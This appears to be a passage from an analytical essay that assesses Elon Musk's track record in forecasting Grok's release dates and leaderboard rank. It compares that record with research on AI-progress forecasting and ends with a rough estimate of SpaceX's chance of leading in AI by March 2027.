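Leaders of rival AI companies have a better forecasting record than Musk's predictions about Grok's rank would suggest. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd reckons that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

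Musk's release forecasts mostly fit that range of one to three times the promised wait. Grok 3 took 1.3 times as long as he said in July 2024, and Grok 4.7 took 1.7 times as long as his four-week estimate. Grok 5 has so far taken 2.8 times as long as he told investors in November 2025. The wait will pass three times his estimate on 30 December if SpaceXAI hasn't released the model by then.

If Todd's range applied to the September forecast, SpaceX would take the lead between March 2027 and March 2028. But his finding is about how fast the whole field improves. If five labs all reached a milestone a year late, the heads of all five would have been only slightly too optimistic. Only one lab can be first, so if all five heads forecast that their lab would be first by March, at least four would be wrong.

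Todd's main result, that people usually underestimate AI progress, may count against Musk, because they would tend to underestimate Anthropic's and OpenAI's progress too. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

The pattern isn't universal, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about that year's benchmarks were mostly good. The median for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, while on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasters were 20 points too low. Sceptics have been wrong too. Todd recalls that Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast about AI's progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Schmidt's forecast turned out to be right.

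### Dates as targets

Musk's forecasts outside AI have a similar reputation. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. In 2017 he aimed to land two cargo ships on Mars in 2022, and SpaceX landed none. His habit of picking best-case dates probably carries over to his AI forecasts. But these cases are weaker evidence of how hard his AI goals were, because several labs had already built models of the kind he wanted to match, while nobody had built a car or a rocket that could do those things.

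The best defence of Musk is that he uses dates as targets. A team may work faster towards a deadline it has a 20% chance of meeting than one it has a 90% chance of meeting. xAI built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days, and a more cautious company might have planned for two years. Grok 2 and Grok 3 were released late, but xAI still took first place twice within two years of its founding. It was still near the top in January 2026, when Polymarket traders considered it practically certain of second place in the arena, according to Orrery's *The market moved*.

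His critics have also dismissed him too early. In June 2026 the AI researcher Yann LeCun called xAI a failure because its founding team had left. 数字力场's *马斯克做不好AI，但马斯克已超越AI* (2026) quoted him approvingly and argued that Musk was brilliant at hardware but still no good at software. Seven weeks later Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's best model on the Artificial Analysis index, so LeCun's view that June was less accurate than Musk's.

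This is a good defence of Musk as a manager, but it gives outsiders no reason to raise their odds. A target that a team hits one time in five has a 20% chance of being met, whatever its effect on morale. Musk can also distinguish targets from forecasts. In August he gave investors a target for power and cooling and a lower figure that he expected, but he gave no such second figure for Grok's ranking.

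### A rough estimate

A reasonable estimate of the chance that SpaceX will lead in AI in late March 2027 is about 7%, though anything from 3% to 15% seems defensible. Musk's record on forecasts of Grok's rank gives 14%, and Grok's share of days in first place gives 9%. Both figures should come down a little because, by 5 December, SpaceXAI had gone 75 days without a full release and trailed badly on the newer tests. The old market price of 3% reflects too little trading to justify lowering the estimate that far, and a very good Grok 5 or a pause by rivals could still raise the odds quickly.

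The first half of the forecast is more likely, at perhaps 15%. Grok 4.8 was already in testing, so the chance of a full release by 24 December may be about even. But Musk had suggested that it would take Grok 4.9 to match Astra and Fable, so the chance that Grok 4.8 would match them if released seems to be about 30%.
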